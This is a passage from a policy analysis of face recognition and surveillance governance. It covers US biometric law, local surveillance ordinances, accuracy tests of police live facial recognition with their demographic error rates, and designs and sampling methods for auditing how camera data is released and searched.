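The United States has no general federal privacy law. The strongest state law on biometrics is the Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008, which requires a company to tell people in writing and get their written permission before it scans their faces. People can sue a company that violates their rights under the act for $1,000 if the company was negligent, or $5,000 if it acted recklessly or intentionally. In 2019 the state's supreme court ruled that they can sue without showing any further harm.

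Large numbers of small claims have changed what companies do. Clearview AI, which built a face search engine from billions of online photographs, settled an Illinois case in 2022 by agreeing not to sell access to its database to most private companies in the United States.

The sums can also become absurdly large. The restaurant chain White Castle warned the court that it could owe more than $17 billion if each scan of an employee's fingerprint counted as a separate violation. The court ruled in 2023 that each scan did, but in 2024 legislators limited each person to one payment for repeated scans of the same kind.

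The Illinois law does not apply to government agencies or their contractors, so it does not protect people from police cameras. Texas has a similar biometric law, but only its attorney general can enforce it. Since 2021, Portland, Oregon, has gone further than Illinois in one respect by banning private businesses from using face recognition in places open to the public, and people can sue over violations.

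### Local votes on surveillance

More than 20 American cities and counties have adopted surveillance ordinances, many based on a model that the ACLU began promoting in 2016. A typical ordinance requires a public hearing and a council vote before an agency buys surveillance technology. The agency must also publish a policy on how it will use the technology and report on it every year.

Studies of these ordinances have found that they change what cities document more than what they buy. A 2019 study by Meg Young and colleagues found that Seattle's ordinance produced detailed public descriptions of the city's systems, but that in notable cases city employees did not recognise that a system relied on machine learning. Councillors reading the descriptions of those systems therefore could not have known to ask about error rates.

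New York City requires its police to publish policies but not to get the council's approval. The city's inspector general found in 2022 that the police had used vague, repeated wording and grouped different technologies together, making it hard to tell what each one did.

Neither study compared purchases with those of similar cities without an ordinance. An agency might drop a plan because it expects to lose the vote, and a count of rejected proposals would not include that plan. San Diego's ordinance did not stop the city from buying license plate readers.

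Voters can also weaken such rules. In 2024 San Francisco's voters allowed the police to use new surveillance technology for up to a year before submitting a policy for approval.

### A duty of loyalty

Legislators cannot list every harmful use in advance. Jack Balkin, a law professor at Yale, proposes treating companies that hold people's data as "information fiduciaries", who, like doctors and lawyers, must be loyal to the people who depend on them. A lawyer may charge for her work but may not sell a client's secrets to the other side. A similar duty might prevent a camera company from selling records of a driver's movements to her insurer, even if no rule mentioned insurers.

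In *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019), Lina Khan and David Pozen object that directors already owe loyalty to the company and its shareholders under the law of Delaware, where most large American technology companies are registered. If a company makes its money by tracking people, being loyal to them means earning less. Khan and Pozen argue that directors could not fully serve both shareholders and the people tracked, and that a duty weak enough to leave the business model unchanged would achieve little. They also fear that it would distract legislators from stronger measures, such as restricting the business model.

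Balkin replies that directors may not break the law to make money for shareholders, so a statute could put the public's interests first. This answers the legal objection, but directors would still have a financial incentive to interpret the statutory duty narrowly and wait for someone to sue.

A city or police force has no shareholders to serve, but the people it observes can have conflicting interests. The same camera films a wanted man and the woman he might attack, and the police cannot be loyal to both. A narrower duty not to exploit anyone's data for the operator's own gain or use it for an unrelated purpose would be more workable. It would hardly restrict the rescue service in Aalborg. Calling an operator a fiduciary does not by itself create this duty. India's data protection act of 2023 calls the organisations that control data "data fiduciaries" but mostly gives them ordinary data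 protection duties.

### One shopper's complaint

Suppose face recognition in a supermarket wrongly matches a shopper, Elena, to a suspected thief, and a guard tells her to leave. The table shows her options in the EU and in Illinois, and what would change if police had run the system and stopped her.

| | Finding out | Getting the data | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shop in the EU | The shop must disclose the scanning | She can request it, normally with an answer within a month | Complaint to the regulator, and compensation for proven damage |
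| Police in the EU | Police can withhold details to protect an investigation | She can ask, or have the regulator check for her | Complaint, and compensation if police broke data protection law |
| Shop in Illinois | The shop must tell her in writing before scanning | No general right, but her lawyers can demand it in a lawsuit | $1,000 or $5,000 without proof of harm |
| Police in the US | No general duty to tell her | Public records request, which police may refuse | Damages if officers violated her constitutional rights |

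The EU shop may not know Elena's name, so she may have to send a photograph for it to find her record, as Rajah did in London. If the shop has already deleted her face data, it may have little to give her. Her complaint to the regulator would still be strong, because the shop probably had no right to scan anyone. Compensation is less certain, because she must prove that she suffered distress, and a lawsuit could cost more than she would win. The Court of Justice ruled in 2023 that the distress need not reach a minimum level of seriousness.

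The AI Act also gives people a right to an explanation when a high-risk system contributes to a decision that significantly affects them. The rules that define high-risk systems do not apply until December 2027, so she probably could not use this right yet.

In Chicago, Elena could sue the shop for scanning her without written permission, and it would owe her the same amount as a customer it never flagged. Thousands of customers could sue together, which makes the case worth a lawyer's time. But the Illinois law sets no standard of accuracy, so a shop with everyone's permission could keep misidentifying her. She could not bring this claim in neighboring Indiana.

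If American police had stopped her, she would have to show that the officers lacked reasonable grounds, and they would be immune from damages unless they had violated a clearly established right. Robert Williams had a much stronger case. Detroit police arrested him in 2020 after a false face recognition match and held him for about 30 hours. In 2024 the city paid him $300,000 and agreed not to arrest people on face recognition results alone.

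If the guard had quietly followed Elena round the shop instead of confronting her, she would have had no reason to use any of these rights. The US Federal Trade Commission addressed this problem in 2023, after finding that the pharmacy chain Rite Aid had wrongly flagged thousands of customers. It banned Rite Aid from using face recognition for security for five years. If the company used such a system after that, it would have to notify people when it added them to a watchlist and when it acted against them because of an alert. Legislators could require every operator to give these notices, allowing a delay where a notice would warn a real suspect.

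## Auditing accuracy and use

Most errors and misuse are less visible than a guard throwing a shopper out, so regulators and councils need auditors to find them. An audit has to establish whether the system works as claimed and for whom, whether the rules permitted each use, and whether the rules themselves are fair. A good answer to one of these questions does not settle the others. For example, an accurate system is especially dangerous to a woman whose former partner can use it to search for her, and an accurate log may record searches that no city should allow.

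### How a field test works

An operator's own records reveal little about accuracy. When police scan a crowd, nobody knows how many wanted people walked past unnoticed, so nobody can calculate the share the software missed. The records also don't show how many Black or white people passed the camera, so nobody can use the false alerts to calculate an error rate for each group.

The National Physical Laboratory, the UK's measurement institute, avoids both problems by using volunteers whose identities it knows. Its latest published test of police live facial recognition, *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026), covers software that Essex Police uses. The test reuses video from five police deployments in London and Cardiff in the summer of 2022. The volunteers were 401 actors, extras and teenage police cadets, including 98 Asian, 111 Black and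 168 white people.

Each volunteer wore a numbered badge and walked past the cameras about ten times, among roughly 132,000 members of the public. Staff scanned the badge on each of the 3,988 walks, so the researchers knew who should appear in the video and when. Volunteers did not have to face the camera, but they were told not to look down at a phone.

The laboratory then ran the video through the software twice, with a different watchlist each time. The first contained the volunteers' photographs and about 180,000 police custody photographs of other people, so the laboratory could measure how often the software recognised the volunteers. The second contained only the custody photographs, so any match with a volunteer had to be false.

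With its threshold set to 55, as in some police deployments, the software recognised volunteers on 89% of walks and raised seven false alerts, a rate of 0.17%. False alerts rise roughly in proportion to the length of the watchlist, so the laboratory estimated a rate of 1 in 5,700 for a list of 18,000 photographs and 1 in 57,000 for a list of 1,800. The Metropolitan Police recorded about one false alert per 300,000 faces in 2026, but it used different software and its own settings.

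Conditions on the day affected recognition slightly more than ethnicity or gender did. The software recognised 84% of volunteers on one day in Oxford Street and 93% on another at Piccadilly Circus. All five test days were bright and sunny, so the results provide little evidence about how the software performs in rain or after dark. The test also did not measure whether officers would notice that a match was wrong.

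### Why rare errors need large samples

The seven false alerts involved only three volunteers. The published rates imply that one Black woman accounted for five of them, and a Black man and an Asian man for one each. Someone who resembles a face on the watchlist will probably resemble it on every walk, so ten walks by one person provide much less evidence than one walk each by ten people.

An auditor who finds no errors in n independent trials can be 95% confident that the true error rate is below about 3/n, but cannot conclude that it is zero. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no errors is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n.

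| False match rate to rule out | Different people who must pass without an error |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 or worse | 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 or worse | 30,000 |
| 1 in 300,000 or worse | 900,000 |

To make the same claim about Black women, an auditor would need to test that many Black women, and the laboratory had 60. Its very long watchlist partly makes up for this, because each walk gives the software more chances to make an error, but it does not add any people to the test.

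A live trial can produce too few errors to estimate the error rate precisely. *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* (Liang, 2026) reports that London's rail police spent £320,000 scanning more than 500,000 faces, with one false match and no arrests directly from the technology. One false match in 500,000 scans is compatible with a true error rate from about 1 in 90,000 to 1 in 20 million.

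The laboratory considers the Corsight software "equitable" at a threshold of 55 because the differences between groups were not statistically significant, so chance could plausibly explain them. But it also says there were too few alerts to reveal a difference in false alerts. The observed false alert rate was 0.83% for Black women and zero for white volunteers. A police force that described these results as proof of equal treatment would be misleading the public. Publishing the largest gap that the results cannot rule out would be more honest.

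An auditor could get more evidence cheaply from still photographs. The custody pictures show about 116,000 people, which gives more than six billion possible pairs of different people. Still photographs lack the shadows and awkward angles of a street, so this would supplement the field test rather than replace it.

### How the threshold changes the gap

Lower thresholds produced enough false alerts to show a clear difference between groups. The table gives the results with the full list of 180,000 photographs.

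| Threshold | Volunteers recognised | False alerts, white | False alerts, Asian | False alerts, Black | False alerts, Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 95% | 0.30% | 3.27% | 6.98% | 10.24% |
| 45 | 94% | 0.12% | 0.71% | 3.52% | 5.02% |
| 50 | 92% | 0% | 0.20% | 1.71% | 2.67% |
| 55 | 89% | 0% | 0.10% | 0.54% | 0.83% |
| 60 | 87% | 0% | 0% | 0.18% | 0.33% |
| 63 | 83% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

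Lowering the threshold from 63 to 40 would find about 12 more of every 100 wanted people who passed the cameras, but most of the additional false alerts would involve Black and Asian people. The software scores pairs of strangers differently depending on who they are, so a threshold well above the scores of nearly all pairs of white strangers can still produce false matches for many pairs of Black women.

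An average false alert rate can hide differences between groups. Police guidance in England and Wales suggests that fewer than 1 in 1,000 passers-by should trigger a false alert in most operations. At a threshold of 50 with 18,000 photographs, the estimated average of 1 in 1,900 meets the guidance, but the rate for Black women is about 1 in 375. With only 1,800 photographs, their rate falls to about 1 in 3,700, and the laboratory considers the same software equitable at the same threshold. Black women would still be more likely than others to trigger a false alert, but far fewer of them would do so.

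The makeup of the watchlist can also affect who is wrongly flagged. The laboratory used equal numbers of men and women and of Asian, Black and white people. Software is more likely to confuse people of the same sex and ethnicity, so a real list of mostly Black men could cause more false alerts for Black men than the test suggests. False alerts can also harm the person on the list by creating a false record of where he was.

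A threshold that works for one product may not work for another. The National Physical Laboratory (2023) tested the NEC software used by the London and South Wales forces. It estimated a false alert rate of about 1 in 6,000 for a list of 10,000 at a threshold of 0.6, and recommended using that threshold or a higher one. Essex Police, which uses Corsight's software, said it would set its system at "0.6 or above" to treat groups equally. Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause* reports that campaigners pointed out the figure came from the NEC test. If 0.6 corresponds to 60 on Corsight's scale, the setting later did fairly well, but Essex could not have known that from the NEC test. For the same reason, a new version of the same product needs a new test.

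### Test results that nobody published

The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) found much clearer bias in the system police have used since 2014 to search custody photographs after a crime. It tested software from Cognitec. At a low threshold, the software's false match rate was 0.04% for white people, 4.0% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people, rising to 9.9% for Black women.

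Wilding and Boffey report that Home Office tests in 2022 had already found more false positives among women than men, and differences between racial groups. The data protection regulator, the ICO, heard about the bias more than a year after police chiefs did. In the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), its deputy commissioner called it disappointing that nobody had told the regulator, despite its regular contact with the Home Office and the police. The APCC, which represents elected police and crime commissioners, concluded that police had deployed the technology without adequate safeguards.

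The testing found the problem, but the people who could have objected did not know the results, and the police chiefs who did know restored the lower threshold. A law could require operators to send the results of every test to the regulator and publish them before using the software.

The laboratory also tested the Home Office's replacement, from Idemia. The Home Office's *Summary* says police can use it at settings with "no significant demographic variation". How reassuring that is depends partly on how many errors the test produced.

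### Recording what leaves the system

An accuracy test cannot show what an operator does with correct results. Yusaku Fujii, whose test of public acceptance appeared earlier, has designed an audit system for this, called the Verifiable Record of AI Output. It does not limit what the cameras collect or how the AI works. It controls what leaves the system, in six steps described by Zorz and in *No Trust Without Trust Infrastructure* (2026):

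1. A government agency turns publicly debated rules into conditions that software can check.
2. An independent body called the Recorder runs an outbound firewall around the operator's AI. Every result has to pass through it to get out.
3. Before releasing a result, the operator declares which cameras it used, what period they cover and what the result is for. The declaration also names the recipient and includes a hash of the result.
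4. The Recorder checks the declaration against the rules and allows or blocks the release. It has no decryption keys, so it cannot see the result.
5. The Recorder writes the declaration and its decision to a tamper-resistant ledger.
6. Auditors make surprise checks, comparing what the operator declared with what it sent. The hash exposes an operator that hands them a different file.

Suppose an operator says it is looking for a missing child but is really following a journalist. The Recorder allows the release because the declared purpose is permitted. In a surprise check, auditors would see the journalist in the released footage. They could also ask the court or the police whether anyone had authorised a search for a child. The ledger shows who made the request, and that operator could face administrative penalties, prosecution and public exposure.

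The contextual integrity software described earlier had the same weakness, because the camera office labelled its own data. Fujii's system does not prevent false labels either, but it makes them risky.

His June 2026 version adds a score from 0 to 1 for how well each release follows the rules. The AI calculates it by multiplying a score for the release's purpose by a score for its content. For example, a release made in a search for a child might score 0.95 for purpose but only 0.4 for content if it also shows dozens of other children, which gives a total of 0.38. A program with fixed behaviour can repeat the calculation and expose a false total. It cannot verify that the court order exists, so auditors have to check that with the court.

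The score seems more precise than the judgement behind it, because somebody has to decide that the extra children make the content worth 0.4 rather than 0.7. A list of conditions that a release must meet would be easier for residents to understand and challenge.

Police software is starting to include similar records. *OmniEye* (2026) describes a system for reviewing body-camera video, developed with the police in Rochester, New York. Its log links each AI answer to the question and the sections of video behind it, and keeps human corrections. If the AI wrongly reported a weapon and an officer corrected it, a defence lawyer with access to the log could see both. The published evaluation gives few details of the footage because of police restrictions on disclosure, so outsiders would find it hard to judge how widely the results apply.

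### How many releases to check

Fujii told Zorz that the expected cost of getting caught should exceed the expected benefit of misuse. As a formula:

chance of detection × penalty > gain from misuse

Suppose an employee can sell a record of a driver's movements for £500. If auditors check 2% of releases at random and recognise every false declaration they check, the penalty must exceed £500 ÷ 0.02 = £25,000 to make the sale unprofitable on average. If they recognise only half, the chance of detection is 1% and the penalty must exceed £50,000.

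The formula works best for people who misuse data for money and correctly estimate their chances of getting caught. A man obsessed with his former partner may not care about the fine. If the city pays the fine, the money comes from taxpayers, including the people whose data the city misused, so the person who made the false declaration should face consequences too. Criminologists generally find that a higher chance of getting caught deters people more than a harsher punishment does, which is a reason to check more releases rather than just raise the fine.

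Random checks are good at detecting repeated improper releases but are likely to miss a single one. If auditors check a random 2% of releases, they have a 2% chance of catching a given improper release and about a 64% chance (1 − 0.98⁵⁰) of catching at least one of 50.

Auditors can improve these odds by concentrating on the most dangerous releases. Suppose a city makes 9,000 releases of traffic counts and 1,000 releases of searches for a person each year, and auditors have time to check 200 of them. Instead of spreading the checks evenly, they could check 20 counts and 180 searches.

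| Improper searches | Chance of catching at least one, with even checks | With 180 checks on searches |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 18% |
| 10 | 18% | 86% |
| 50 | 64% | Over 99.9% |

The penalty needed to deter the £500 sale would fall from £25,000 to about £2,800. But an employee who knew about this plan could declare a search as a traffic count, and auditors would have only about a 0.2% chance of checking it. *Governing AI Output in Autonomous Driving* suggests rules on how much data each kind of release may contain, which would stop someone from sending an hour of video as a "count". A name takes up hardly more space than a number, though, so auditors would still need to check plenty of supposedly harmless releases.

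In the version for self-driving cars, the system can send urgent results immediately and report them to the Recorder minutes or days later. A city that copied this should check every emergency release afterwards, because labelling results "urgent" could otherwise become the easiest way to avoid the rules.

### Reading the search log

Most cities have nothing like Fujii's system, but many networks keep an audit log that a reviewer can use now. The stated reasons for searches are often the weakest part of the log, because "investigation" fits almost any search and an officer can make up a reason that sounds official.

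A reviewer therefore needs other records to compare with the log. She can pick searches at random, ask for the case number, and check that the case existed and involved that vehicle, and that the officer was working on it. She can also look for patterns, such as one officer repeatedly searching for the same plate. The second check would probably have exposed the Kansas police chief who kept looking up his former girlfriend, whatever reasons he entered for the searches.

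Shared accounts make such checks unreliable because the log records an account rather than a person. 404 Media reported in 2025 that a federal drug agent had used the password of a detective in Palos Heights, Illinois, to run immigration searches on Flock. Personal logins with a second step, such as a code sent to the officer's phone, make account sharing harder, but they do not stop an officer from running a search for a friend and reading out the result.

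Searches by outside agencies are the hardest to review. Pflugerville, Texas, had 1.6 million of them. Checking 1% of these, at ten minutes each, would take one person about a year and a half, and the city could not open the other agencies' case files. A nationwide search appears in thousands of cities' logs, so each city would be repeating the others' work. It would be more efficient for a state auditor to audit searches at the police force that made them, and for cities to share data only with forces that accept such audits.

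Serious reviews are not routine. In 2020 California's state auditor examined four police agencies that use license plate readers and found that they had not adequately monitored searches. Minnesota requires police forces that use the readers to arrange an independent audit every two years, and it makes the results public. That is a reasonable minimum, but a driver whose former partner is using the readers to track her needs someone to notice much sooner.

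### Who may see the log

If only the operator can read the access log, misuse may stay hidden. Fujii, Yoshiura and colleagues (2016), in *Abuse Prevention of Street Camera Network by Browsing-History Disclosure*, proposed disclosing who had viewed street-camera footage. But the log is also sensitive. If an entry showed that police had searched for a certain plate near a women's refuge, a violent man could learn where to look, or a suspect could learn of the search.

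For each search, a city could publish the agency, date, type of offence and number of cameras searched, but let only auditors see the plates and names. It could later notify the people searched for, unless a court agreed that this would put someone in danger. Small towns would need to publish less detail, since one search for a rare offence may point to a particular family.

Replacing plates with hashes would not hide them. Seven letters and digits can be combined in about 78 billion ways, and a modern graphics card can calculate an ordinary hash for every combination within a minute. Anyone could then look up which plate produced each hash. The output hashes in Fujii's ledger could have the same weakness when a result is short, such as a plate and a time. Adding a long secret random number to each result before hashing it would fix this, as long as auditors could obtain the number.

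The operator also has to decide how long to keep the log. *Governing AI Output in Autonomous Driving* suggests periods such as three months or a year, with a random selection kept for longer. A driver who discovers after two years that her insurer bought data on her movements might find that the evidence has been deleted. Logs contain far less personal information than footage, so a city can reasonably delete footage after days and keep the log for years.

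### Getting round the Recorder

Someone who bypasses the firewall, such as an employee who photographs a screen with a phone, leaves no entry in the ledger. Fujii relies on ordinary security to prevent this. Auditors could also set traps, for example by driving a specially registered car past the cameras and checking whether its movements appear in data that brokers sell. If they do, someone must have leaked them, even if the ledger has no record of it.

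A city also has to decide who counts as outside the firewall. The version for self-driving cars lets data move freely within one company's system. If a city treated a police control room as inside, officers could follow anyone on their screens without declaring it. The firewall therefore has to separate the AI from the operator's own staff, as well as the city from the rest of the world.

The Recorder might also start to serve the operators it is supposed to check. Fujii told Zorz that a court or an independent body close to the courts could do the job, with several parties overseeing it, but he named no existing institution. In his papers, he proposes assigning auditors by random rotation, paying large rewards to whistleblowers, and making operators pay for the system, including the surprise checks. Charging operators is fair, but the law should fix the payments so that an operator cannot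 punish a strict Recorder by cutting its budget.

Attestation and zero-knowledge proofs could help show that the Recorder had applied the published rules. They would not show that it had chosen its surprise checks honestly. A public lottery could show that, if the Recorder committed to its list of releases before the draw.

### Auditing the rules

Fujii's system enforces whatever rules a city adopts. If those rules allow face searches only in the poorest district, every declaration can be true and every release can be permitted, and the surprise checks will find no violations.

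To find unfair rules, an auditor has to compare how they affect different people. For example, police might scan faces on 40 days in one district and ten days in another with the same population, with 5,000 people passing each day and a false alert rate of 1 in 10,000 in both. The first district would get about 20 false alerts and the second about five. Residents of the first would suffer four times as many errors, even though the software is equally accurate in both districts. They would also have their faces scanned four times as often, which matters even to people the software never flags.

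The difference might be justified if the first district had far more robberies and the cameras helped to solve them. Recorded crime is an imperfect guide, because police find more of some offences where they spend more time. The auditor should also use surveys of crime victims and check how many alerts led to charges, and for which offences. If most alerts in the first district ended in no action or concerned minor offences, the case for going there so often would be weak.

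An auditor can measure these effects but should not decide alone how many scans a robbery justifies. Elected representatives should decide that, and courts should step in if a rule discriminates unlawfully. If operators publish enough data, residents can begin checking for themselves. The Metropolitan Police's record lists the place, scans, alerts and arrests for each deployment, so anyone can compare how often the cameras are used in Croydon and Richmond.
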